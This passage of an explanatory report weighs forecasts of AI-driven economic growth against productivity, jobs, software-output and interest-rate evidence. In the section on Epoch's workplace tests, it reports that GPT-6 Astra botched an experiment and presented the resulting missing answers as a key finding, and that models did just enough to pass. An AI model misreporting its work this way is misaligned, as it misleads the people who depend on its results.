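Some limits on growth would remain even with excellent robots. AI cannot create land or mineral deposits, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, and political and organisational change can also hold back the economy. Data centres and robots need electricity, and getting permits to build a new power line may take years. More AI workers would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

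These limits differ in how long they are likely to last. AI could help find substitutes for scarce materials, and robots could build power stations faster, so energy and materials may delay fast growth more than prevent it. With AI, researchers could run more trials at once and choose better drugs to test, though they would still have to wait for each trial to finish. Regulation is the hardest to predict because it depends on what governments choose. A country that let AI practise medicine would grow faster than one that did not, and other countries might then loosen their rules to compete, but a serious accident could lead governments everywhere to tighten them.

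Accidents and attacks could also reduce output directly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. If output depends on every link in a chain, an attacker needs to break only one, and an AI system that is very good at software could help someone hack the financial system. The fast-growth models in the previous section leave out this kind of damage.

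Customers prefer to get some services from a person. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly, never tires and matches the best human therapists, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. His argument is strong for medicine, where people mostly want to get better. It is weaker for professional sport, which Jones and Tonetti list among the tasks likely to stay human, because fans pay to watch people compete. If people spend a growing share of their income on human services as other goods become cheap, those services could slow growth in the way Baumol described. But growth can continue without them if people treat them as pleasant extras, which would make them supplementary in Restrepo's sense.

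### Acemoglu's estimate

The most widely cited low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. His 2024 paper estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. It multiplied the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost savings in that share. For example, if a task accounts for 10% of costs and AI halves its cost, total costs fall by 5%.

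MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. Tasks exposed to AI made up 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of GDP

On those tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27%, and labour accounted for 53.5% of the total:

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or a saving of about 14%

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. That is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

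Progress in AI has made several of these inputs out of date. The 27% saving came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write documents and answer customers, and the 23% came from a study of image recognition. Neither described agents that finish a job themselves. GPT-6 Astra did physics calculations for well under 1% of the cost of an expert, though only on one narrow kind of task. Raising the saving alone to 90% would lift Acemoglu's total to only 2.2%. How much of the economy AI affects matters more. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but assumed that 60% of GDP was exposed, that half of that was profitable to automate and that the saving was 40%. They got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

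The formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever numbers go into it. Even if AI could do every task and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a gain of 53.5% with Acemoglu's labour share, or about 4.4% a year for a decade. The formula is a good approximation for small savings, but it leaves out what an economy would do with a nearly unlimited supply of workers, including building more of them and having them do research. An economist who uses it therefore assumes that AI will not transform the economy in those ways.

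Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. In June 2026 he expected a gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In April he had rejected predictions of widespread automation within a few years, according to *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026). He does not deny that the models are impressive, but in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) he argued that companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, because real intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. That could explain why excellent test results translate poorly into useful work. But the original inputs no longer support a number as low as 0.55%. Defending that forecast now would require evidence that businesses will use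 far more capable systems for only a small part of their work.

Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, gives one reason why the net gain might stay small. AI also creates work, because people have to supervise the systems, correct their mistakes and repair bad code. A simple calculation of time saved can miss this work. Storm also argues that language models cannot reason, but this is hard to reconcile with the proofs and physics calculations that newer models have produced. As systems make fewer mistakes, they should also need less supervision, except where the law requires it.

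### How long adoption takes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even a technology that works well may take decades to change an economy. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, which happens only as fast as people and organisations can change. They count even technologies as important as electricity as "normal". Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole buildings around small motors on each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous and employers need long experience with AI before they trust it.

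Tyler Cowen's case for a slow take-off emphasizes that much of the economy's money goes to government, health care, education and charities, which face little pressure to adopt new methods quickly. The more productive AI becomes elsewhere, the more these human bottlenecks matter. In early 2025 Cowen suggested that AI might add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Over forty years that would leave people about 22% richer than they would otherwise have been, which he regards as a very large change even though hardly anyone would notice it from one year to the next. He nonetheless defended automation as the source of shared prosperity when he interviewed Acemoglu in July 2026 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*.

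The best reply is that an AI worker may need much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. A firm that can hire a remote contractor already knows how to assign work and check the results. An AI worker could also do some of the reorganising itself. And if established firms are slow to reorganise, AI of the kind Byrnes describes, which can found and run companies, could compete with them. This reply is persuasive for software and much office work, but weaker for hospitals and schools, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and public trust.

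In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe AI capabilities are already exploding, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They accept that textbook growth theory allows explosive growth, but think it would require five conditions to hold at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on the goods that AI makes cheap, enough buyers and investment, no destructive cyberattacks, and AI that greatly speeds up research.

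They suggest 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, but they don't call it a forecast. They expect any rise in growth to be gradual, so even that average would require faster growth later. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% over the next ten for income to double in fifteen years.

Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests the most extreme predictions and not their own baseline, which is at least twice the historical rate. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will be explosive, but investors who agreed with them would still expect a very different economy from the one Acemoglu describes.

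### A century and a half at 2%

US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold. Over that period Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and Jones notes that none of these seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. Some of them also made research easier and sped up the discovery of other technologies. Computing is the closest precedent for AI. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

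Conversable Economist raises the possibility that it took all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2%. On this view, new technologies replace old sources of growth as they run out, and AI may be the next to do so. The record is a strong reason to doubt that a technology must raise growth simply because it is impressive and improving fast. Someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become could easily have made the mistake of predicting explosive growth.

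However, no earlier technology could replace labour in general. Tractors could plough fields but not do accounts, so farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not do, many of them new. Acemoglu told Cowen that tasks created since the Second World War account for 40% to 50% of the work Americans now do. AI that could learn each new task as soon as it appeared would break that pattern. Jones himself writes that automating intelligence "arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors", and he considers faster growth "distinctly possible". His work with Tonetti also weakens the case that growth will stay steady, because if most past growth came from automating tasks, a technology that automates them much faster should raise growth.

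### Which tasks stay human, and for how long

Most of this disagreement is about whether AI will remain unable to do some essential tasks, and for how long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces much of the gap between the two sides to weak links. The formula in the table's last column converts a growth forecast into the rate at which the share of tasks left to people must shrink. Growth of 2% a year requires that share to shrink by 1% of its current size each year. Growth of 10% requires almost 5%, and growth of 30% requires about 12%, which halves the share roughly every five years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 and disagrees with Jones because it expects automation to come earlier.

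Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Almost all of these need a body, another person's trust, or both, so progress in robotics may be a better sign of explosive growth than further progress in mathematics or coding. In their model, if 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at those tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. But if AI follows the historical pattern, the two cases look the same for about 75 years. National growth figures could therefore stay ordinary for a long time in either case, and earlier evidence would have to come from the jobs themselves, as employers find out which ones AI can do from start to finish.

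## What AI in use has done to output and jobs so far

AI has brought large gains on individual tasks but smaller gains in finished products. As of late 2026, economists cannot clearly attribute any change in national statistics to AI. The best evidence comes from research and programming, because people in those jobs adopted AI early and their tools record much of what they do.

### A test on real office work

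Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result by the standard it sets for employees, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

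Newer models were tested in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models' failures were mostly in judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their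 own output to better human work, so a person still has to check what they produce.

A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the labour. If a task takes ten hours, and checking and repairing the AI's draft takes six, the AI saves four hours. If a slightly better draft needs no checking, it saves all ten. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time, and now partly automates them. Epoch also removed that task from the test, so the finding that AI failed every task slightly understates what AI can do.

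Tests on other kinds of work also show AI improving from a low base. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and web apps, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. One reader of Epoch's October report noted that the best agent had met this standard on only 2.5% of projects, in a round of tests that included GPT-5, a much older model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do substantially better. In April, Fortune (2026) described an MIT study in which the models of the time mostly did just enough to pass.

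### A company that doubled its programmers' output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

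The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

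How much of the doubling AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same. By this method, AI raised output by about 50%. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, so better models or something unrelated to AI could have caused it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

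The company was also close to an ideal case for gains from AI, because it put no limit on AI use and much of its code was new. In code projects begun before 2022, the gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is still far below an engineer's salary.

All this new code had to be reviewed. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. In response, the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. So the company partly removed the bottleneck by accepting less human scrutiny, and it may not learn for years how much harm that did.

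### From code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. The table combines the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

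| Stage | Output with AI (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The first figure exaggerates the gain because AI tends to write wordy code. Commits, a better measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

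The gain shrinks because each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. Somebody has to decide which changes belong together, review them, test the result and publish it. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by x and human effort stays the same, the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their data implies that

output of the next stage = (0.75/x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where 1 is again the level without AI. They chose the numbers to fit autocomplete, which helps only with writing code and multiplied the lines written by 3.28. With x at 3.28, the formula gives 1.54 for files. Putting 1.54 back in as x gives 1.30 for commits, and repeating the step gives 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured figure for releases was 1.10. Even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% in this model, because people are a weak link at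 all five steps. The formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

But agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%, about twice the maximum the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. If the model is roughly right, these agents must also be helping with the stages after coding. The weak links in software can therefore change, and a forecast based on autocomplete would already have been too low.

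Developers have also released more software, but people don't seem to use more of it. They released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months, the best available measure of their use, stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not rise either.

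The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find among so many, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. They have little more than a year of data since coding agents became common, which doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. Much of the benefit may be in that software.

### Productivity and jobs in the national figures

AI's effect on software development should look small in national statistics, based on a rough calculation. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if every developer produced 30% more finished software of the same value, GDP would rise by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year.

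The quarterly figures are too noisy to show an effect of that size. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rise over the three months was about 1.2%. The first estimate of the annual rate, reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), was 1.3 points lower.

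Productivity growth over a full year is more reliable, and it was 2.4%. That is only slightly above the average of 2.3% a year since late 2019 and the average of 2.2% since 1947. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, when growth averaged 1.5%, but some of the faster growth period came before ChatGPT. These numbers are compatible with a modest contribution from AI, but not with an economy that is already growing at close to 10%.

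There is no mass unemployment either. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration can shrink a labour force even without AI. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, argued that employers couldn't add many jobs because most people who wanted one already had one.

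Workers are getting a smaller share of what they produce. Pay and benefits came to 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly compensation rose by 0.7% after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.4%. Models of automation predict a falling labour share, but the fall could also have other causes, such as the growing power of large companies over prices and wages.

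The clearest sign that AI may be reducing employment is among young people in jobs it can partly do, such as programming and customer service. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Later that year, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the whole economy was changing only slightly faster than when earlier computer technology spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

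Both findings can be true, because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. It is less clear whether AI caused the decline in their employment. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, both of which may also have contributed. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms, which only partly accounts for these other causes. Neither study covers the AI agents in use in 2026.

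### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Some of the recent growth comes from building data centres, and that growth would appear in GDP even if nobody used them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in June that AI infrastructure was contributing more and more to US GDP.

AI investment adds less to GDP than companies spend, because GDP counts only domestic production. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, of which $6 billion goes on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays at its new level, so construction keeps adding to growth only if spending keeps rising.

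AI in use contributes to GDP in other ways. A household's subscription counts as consumption. A company's subscription is a cost of production, so it adds to GDP only if the company also produces more or better output. This kind of growth can continue after construction levels off, and explosive growth would require it.

Productivity figures only partly separate the effects of AI use from those of AI investment. Construction adds hours of work as well as output, so it need not raise output per hour. But people who design chips or make expensive equipment produce a lot of value per hour, so national productivity can rise when such work makes up more of the economy. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 0.1% over the past year, so the national gain did not come from factories in general. AI investment also affects the job figures. Rainey reports that it helped manufacturers add 13,000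 jobs in November, which could hide losses in occupations that AI is starting to replace.

### Lasting bottlenecks or a delay?

Skeptics can attribute the gap between AI's abilities and its effect on output to lasting bottlenecks. Others expect a delay, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises output. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this reorganisation affects official statistics and called the pattern the productivity J-curve.

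If a firm with 100 workers who produce 100 units assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, output falls to 95. Measured productivity falls 5%, because statisticians count the five workers' hours but not the value of the new way of working they are creating. When the redesign is finished, the five return to production and each of the 100 workers produces 20% more, so output rises to 120. Measured productivity has then risen 26% from its low point, which overstates the true improvement. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

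The doubling at He and colleagues' company looks like a small version of this. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the later gain came as they used it more. The company also had to rebuild its review process.

Demirer and colleagues, however, found signs that better models mattered more than practice. Among developers who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect shrank and then levelled off for months, before rising sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a jump at that moment. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after the same release, but too few developers were still working without AI for a precise comparison. The delay could be short if better models are what firms lack, but reorganisation took decades with electricity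 and with computers.

GDP may also miss some benefits. Someone who gets a good answer from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 is better off, but GDP falls by $300. Such benefits are probably real, and economists can estimate them by asking how much money people would accept to give up AI for a month. But they don't count toward a forecast of 10% GDP growth, because GDP excludes them.

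These explanations imply different outcomes over the next few years. If human bottlenecks last, coding activity should keep rising much faster than software releases, and national productivity growth should stay near 2% even as AI test scores improve. Skilled reviewers and others doing the remaining work should become more valuable. If the J-curve explanation is right, productivity growth should rise clearly above its recent 2.3% and stay there for several years, as it did in the late 1990s when investment in computers produced results. Firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of competitors that use the same models. If GDP leaves out most of the benefit, GDP growth should stay ordinary while people value the AI they use more and more.

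If the models themselves are the main limit, progress should come in jumps, as one task after another reaches the point where nobody has to check the result. In an earlier test, Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated when this would happen for parts of his own job. He gave AI a 5% chance of being able to analyse data and write a publishable article about it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. He was only slightly more optimistic about the much duller task of moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, where the AI he tested had trouble with the footnotes. He gave that a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

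## What interest rates should do if investors expect rapid growth

Output and job figures show only what AI has already done. Interest rates can respond sooner, because someone who lends money for thirty years gives up spending now in order to spend later, and her willingness to do so depends on how well she expects to be living by then. Economists summarise that choice in a formula:

r = ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

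Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, p is the yearly chance of human extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption across years, and σ measures how uncertain growth is.

### What each term does

Someone who expects to live as well next year as this year would benefit equally from an extra dollar in either year. If she still prefers to have things sooner and discounts next year's pleasures by 1% (ρ = 1%), she will lend only at a real rate of at least 1%.

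An investor also wants a higher interest rate if she might not live to spend the repayment. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the rate she needs, and amounts to a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years. Extinction differs from the ordinary risk of death because people who expect to die themselves may still save for their children.

Growth matters because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value she gets from an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1 and consumption growing by 2% a year, a dollar next year is worth about 2% less to her than a dollar now, so she needs an extra two percentage points of interest to lend it. Adding 1% for impatience gives a real rate of 3%.

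Economists disagree about γ. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) put the usual estimates between 0.5 and 5. If γ were 5, ordinary growth of 2% would imply a real interest rate of 11% before any allowance for uncertainty, but real rates never exceeded 5% in the data they collected for their first analysis. Values near 1 fit better, at least in this simple formula.

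The last term covers the saving people do because the future is uncertain. Suppose someone has an even chance of consuming 50 or 150 units next year, instead of a certain 100. With γ at 1, an extra unit is worth 1/50 to her in the bad case and 1/150 in the good one. The average is 1/75, a third more than the 1/100 it would be worth with a certain 100. She therefore saves more, although her average consumption is the same, and the extra saving pushes the interest rate down.

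In ordinary times this term is small. If growth typically strays from its average by two percentage points and γ is 1, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. With ten points and a γ of 3, it lowers the rate by 4.5 points. AI could plausibly create that much uncertainty. Wachter and Wachter calibrate a model to the AI industry's investment and forecasts, and get expected long-run growth of about 7% a year with a great deal of risk around it. People in the model dislike uneven consumption about as much as a γ of 1 implies, so if they were certain of 7% growth, the real rate would be about five points higher than with 2% growth. But growth is uncertain and they are fairly averse to risk, so the safe rate rises by only about half a point.

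### Why a boom and extinction both raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Halperin has since said that it grew out of debates with friends in San Francisco who expected AI to soon bring either enormous prosperity or human extinction. In the formula, prosperity raises g and extinction risk raises p, so either would raise the real rate. Chow and colleagues calculate that, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

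Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if AI made everyone rich enough to have whatever they wanted, a bond repayment would be as useless as it would be after extinction. A 5% chance of such abundance would therefore have the same effect on a bond's price as a 5% chance of extinction. A jump in real rates could show that investors expected an enormous change without showing whether they expected it to be good or bad.

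Interest rates depend on borrowing as well as saving. Companies that expect AI to be profitable borrow to build data centres, which also raises rates. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says this is probably happening already, and cites a bond issue by Meta of about $27 billion. Central bankers discuss the effects of saving and borrowing in terms of the natural rate, or r*, the short-term real interest rate they expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 2026 speech that AI would raise r* because companies would invest more and households, expecting higher wages, might save less.

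Companies may instead respond to good news about future technology by delaying projects they could not undo once started. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research in which such delays reduce borrowing today and lower interest rates. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so delay does not look like the main response to AI so far.

### How well the formula fits the past

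The argument depends on real rates rising when people expect faster growth, but many earlier studies found a weak relationship or none. Chow and colleagues think those studies measured real rates badly. For ordinary bonds, they usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation and subtracted it from the yield. In September 2023, US prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead. The usual method would have put the one-year real rate one percentage point too low.

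Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds to measure real rates where such bonds existed. Elsewhere they subtracted professional forecasts of inflation over the next ten years, from a survey covering 89 countries, from nominal yields. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that each government would default. Then they compared changes in ten-year real rates with changes in the growth that forecasters expected over the same period. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the data and the method.

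If the real rate rose by half a point for each point of expected growth, however fast the growth, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the real rate, rather than the 28 that a γ of 1 implies. That would still be far outside anything on record. But nobody knows whether the relationship holds at such growth rates, since no forecaster in the survey predicted anything like them. Changes in expected growth also explain at most about a tenth of the variation in real rates in these comparisons. Chow and colleagues accept that many other things affect rates, such as ageing populations, but argue that growth of 30% would outweigh these other influences.

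A correlation could also arise for other reasons. Over a year or two, for example, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. Chow and colleagues therefore look at ten-year rates, which central banks influence less. In 2023 they also planned to test whether news of valuable patents raised both growth and real rates, but had not finished. The December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite a June 2026 version, describe its evidence more cautiously as a correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth.

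There is much less evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, because nobody has measured how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available nearby. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives, but they do not show that economy-wide interest rates respond. Expecting a disaster that most people would survive could even lower rates, since survivors would badly need their savings.

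### What a possible boom does to a thirty-year bond

Investors are not certain about AI, so the important question is how much a bond's yield should change if they think a boom is merely possible. Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years and nothing before then. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, steady growth of 2% gives a yield of 3%. If interest compounds continuously, the price is

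$100 × e^(−30 × 0.03) = $40.66

If everyone is certain that growth will jump to 30% after ten years, the rate is 3% for ten years and 31% for the next twenty, which averages 21.7%. At that yield, the bond costs 15 cents. The price is so low because buyers expect to be so rich when the bond pays out that they would give up almost nothing today for another $100.

If buyers think either future is possible, they will pay the average of the two prices, weighted by the probabilities.

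| Chance of a boom | Price today | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% |
| 25% | $30.53 | 4.0% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of a boom implies a yield of 3.35%, not the 4.9% found by averaging the yields. The bond is nearly worthless in a boom, so a 10% chance of one can reduce its price by at most 10%. Spread over thirty years, that loss adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield. For the same reason, the price hardly depends on the size of the boom. The bond would be worth only 15 cents less with growth of 50% than with growth of 30%.

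A low yield is therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of a boom, but only weak evidence that they consider one very unlikely. If an economist does not know whether the yield would be 3% or 3.5% without AI, they cannot tell whether investors see no chance of a boom or a 14% chance. Halperin's rule of thumb that each percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates applies only to growth that investors are sure of.

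The effect also depends on the bond's maturity. In this example, the ten-year yield stays at 3% in every row because growth is ordinary for the first ten years. Expectations of a boom in the late 2030s would not affect the ten-year rate in 2026, so the longest bonds are the best place to look for them.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a very similar model to calculate what interest rates would be if every household believed published AI forecasts. The thirty-year real rate would be 7.2% with probabilities based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and 5.7% with those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The one-year rate would stay at about 3% in both cases, because transformative AI within a year is unlikely under either forecast.

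### What Chow and colleagues conclude

Their original post concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years and were not treating it as likely within thirty to fifty years. At the time, the US thirty-year real rate was 1.6%, well below the rates in Maresca's calculation. The post presented its conclusion as one piece of evidence to weigh against others, including detailed forecasts of the technology.

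By March 2026 the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, and Halperin made narrower claims in the Mercatus Center interview. He said that markets did not foresee growth of 30% in the next five or ten years, or "maybe even" the next twenty. He thought growth above 10% would also push rates up a lot, but growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. He thinks a rapid acceleration is quite possible in the long run if AI comes close to automating all human work.

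The bond example is evidence that investors are not counting on a boom within a decade or so, but it is weak evidence about whether they see a one-in-ten chance of one. Even the first conclusion assumes that the formula describes the people who buy bonds, and several economists have built models in which it does not.

### When everyone races to own capital

Maresca's 2025 paper changes the formula in a way that strengthens the case for high rates. In his model, transformative AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the income that went to workers goes to whoever controls the AI. Households that are richer at that moment get a larger share of the AI labour. If the shares are proportional to wealth, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more.

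A household that owns capital, such as machines or buildings, then receives both the usual return and a larger claim on AI income later, while a bond pays only interest. Suppose a machine earns 2% a year and the claim it brings is worth another 8%. Borrowers would have to offer about 10% interest, because lenders could otherwise buy the machine instead. Interest rates can therefore rise far above what capital produces.

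With shares of the AI proportional to wealth, the one-year real rate in the model rises from about 3% to 9.9% using Cotra's probabilities and 16.3% using Metaculus's. The thirty-year rate is a little over 12% in both cases. Making the shares more sensitive to wealth adds much less to the one-year rate, which reaches at most 18.5% even when a small lead in wealth brings a much larger share of the AI.

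Households in this model save about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The saving doesn't benefit them, because they all start out identical and save equally, so none gets ahead of the others. The amount people save can also help tell the two theories apart, because Chow and colleagues attribute high interest rates to people who expect to be rich and so stop saving, while in Maresca's model rates are high even though people save as much as they can.

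The weakest assumption in Maresca's model is that the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household's gain is another's loss. The case for explosive growth rests largely on the opposite idea, that companies can make more AI workers by buying more chips. If households could buy AI labour later, when it was cheap, they would have less reason to compete for it now. Maresca leaves a model with a growing supply of AI workers to future research. His result is best read as a reason rates might rise further than the formula implies if people think only the already rich will benefit from AI.

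### When bondholders miss the gains

A year later, Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, mentioned earlier, the safe rate falls to near zero despite 11% growth. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the prospect of AGI slightly lowers bond yields at every maturity, even if companies adopt the technology very quickly.

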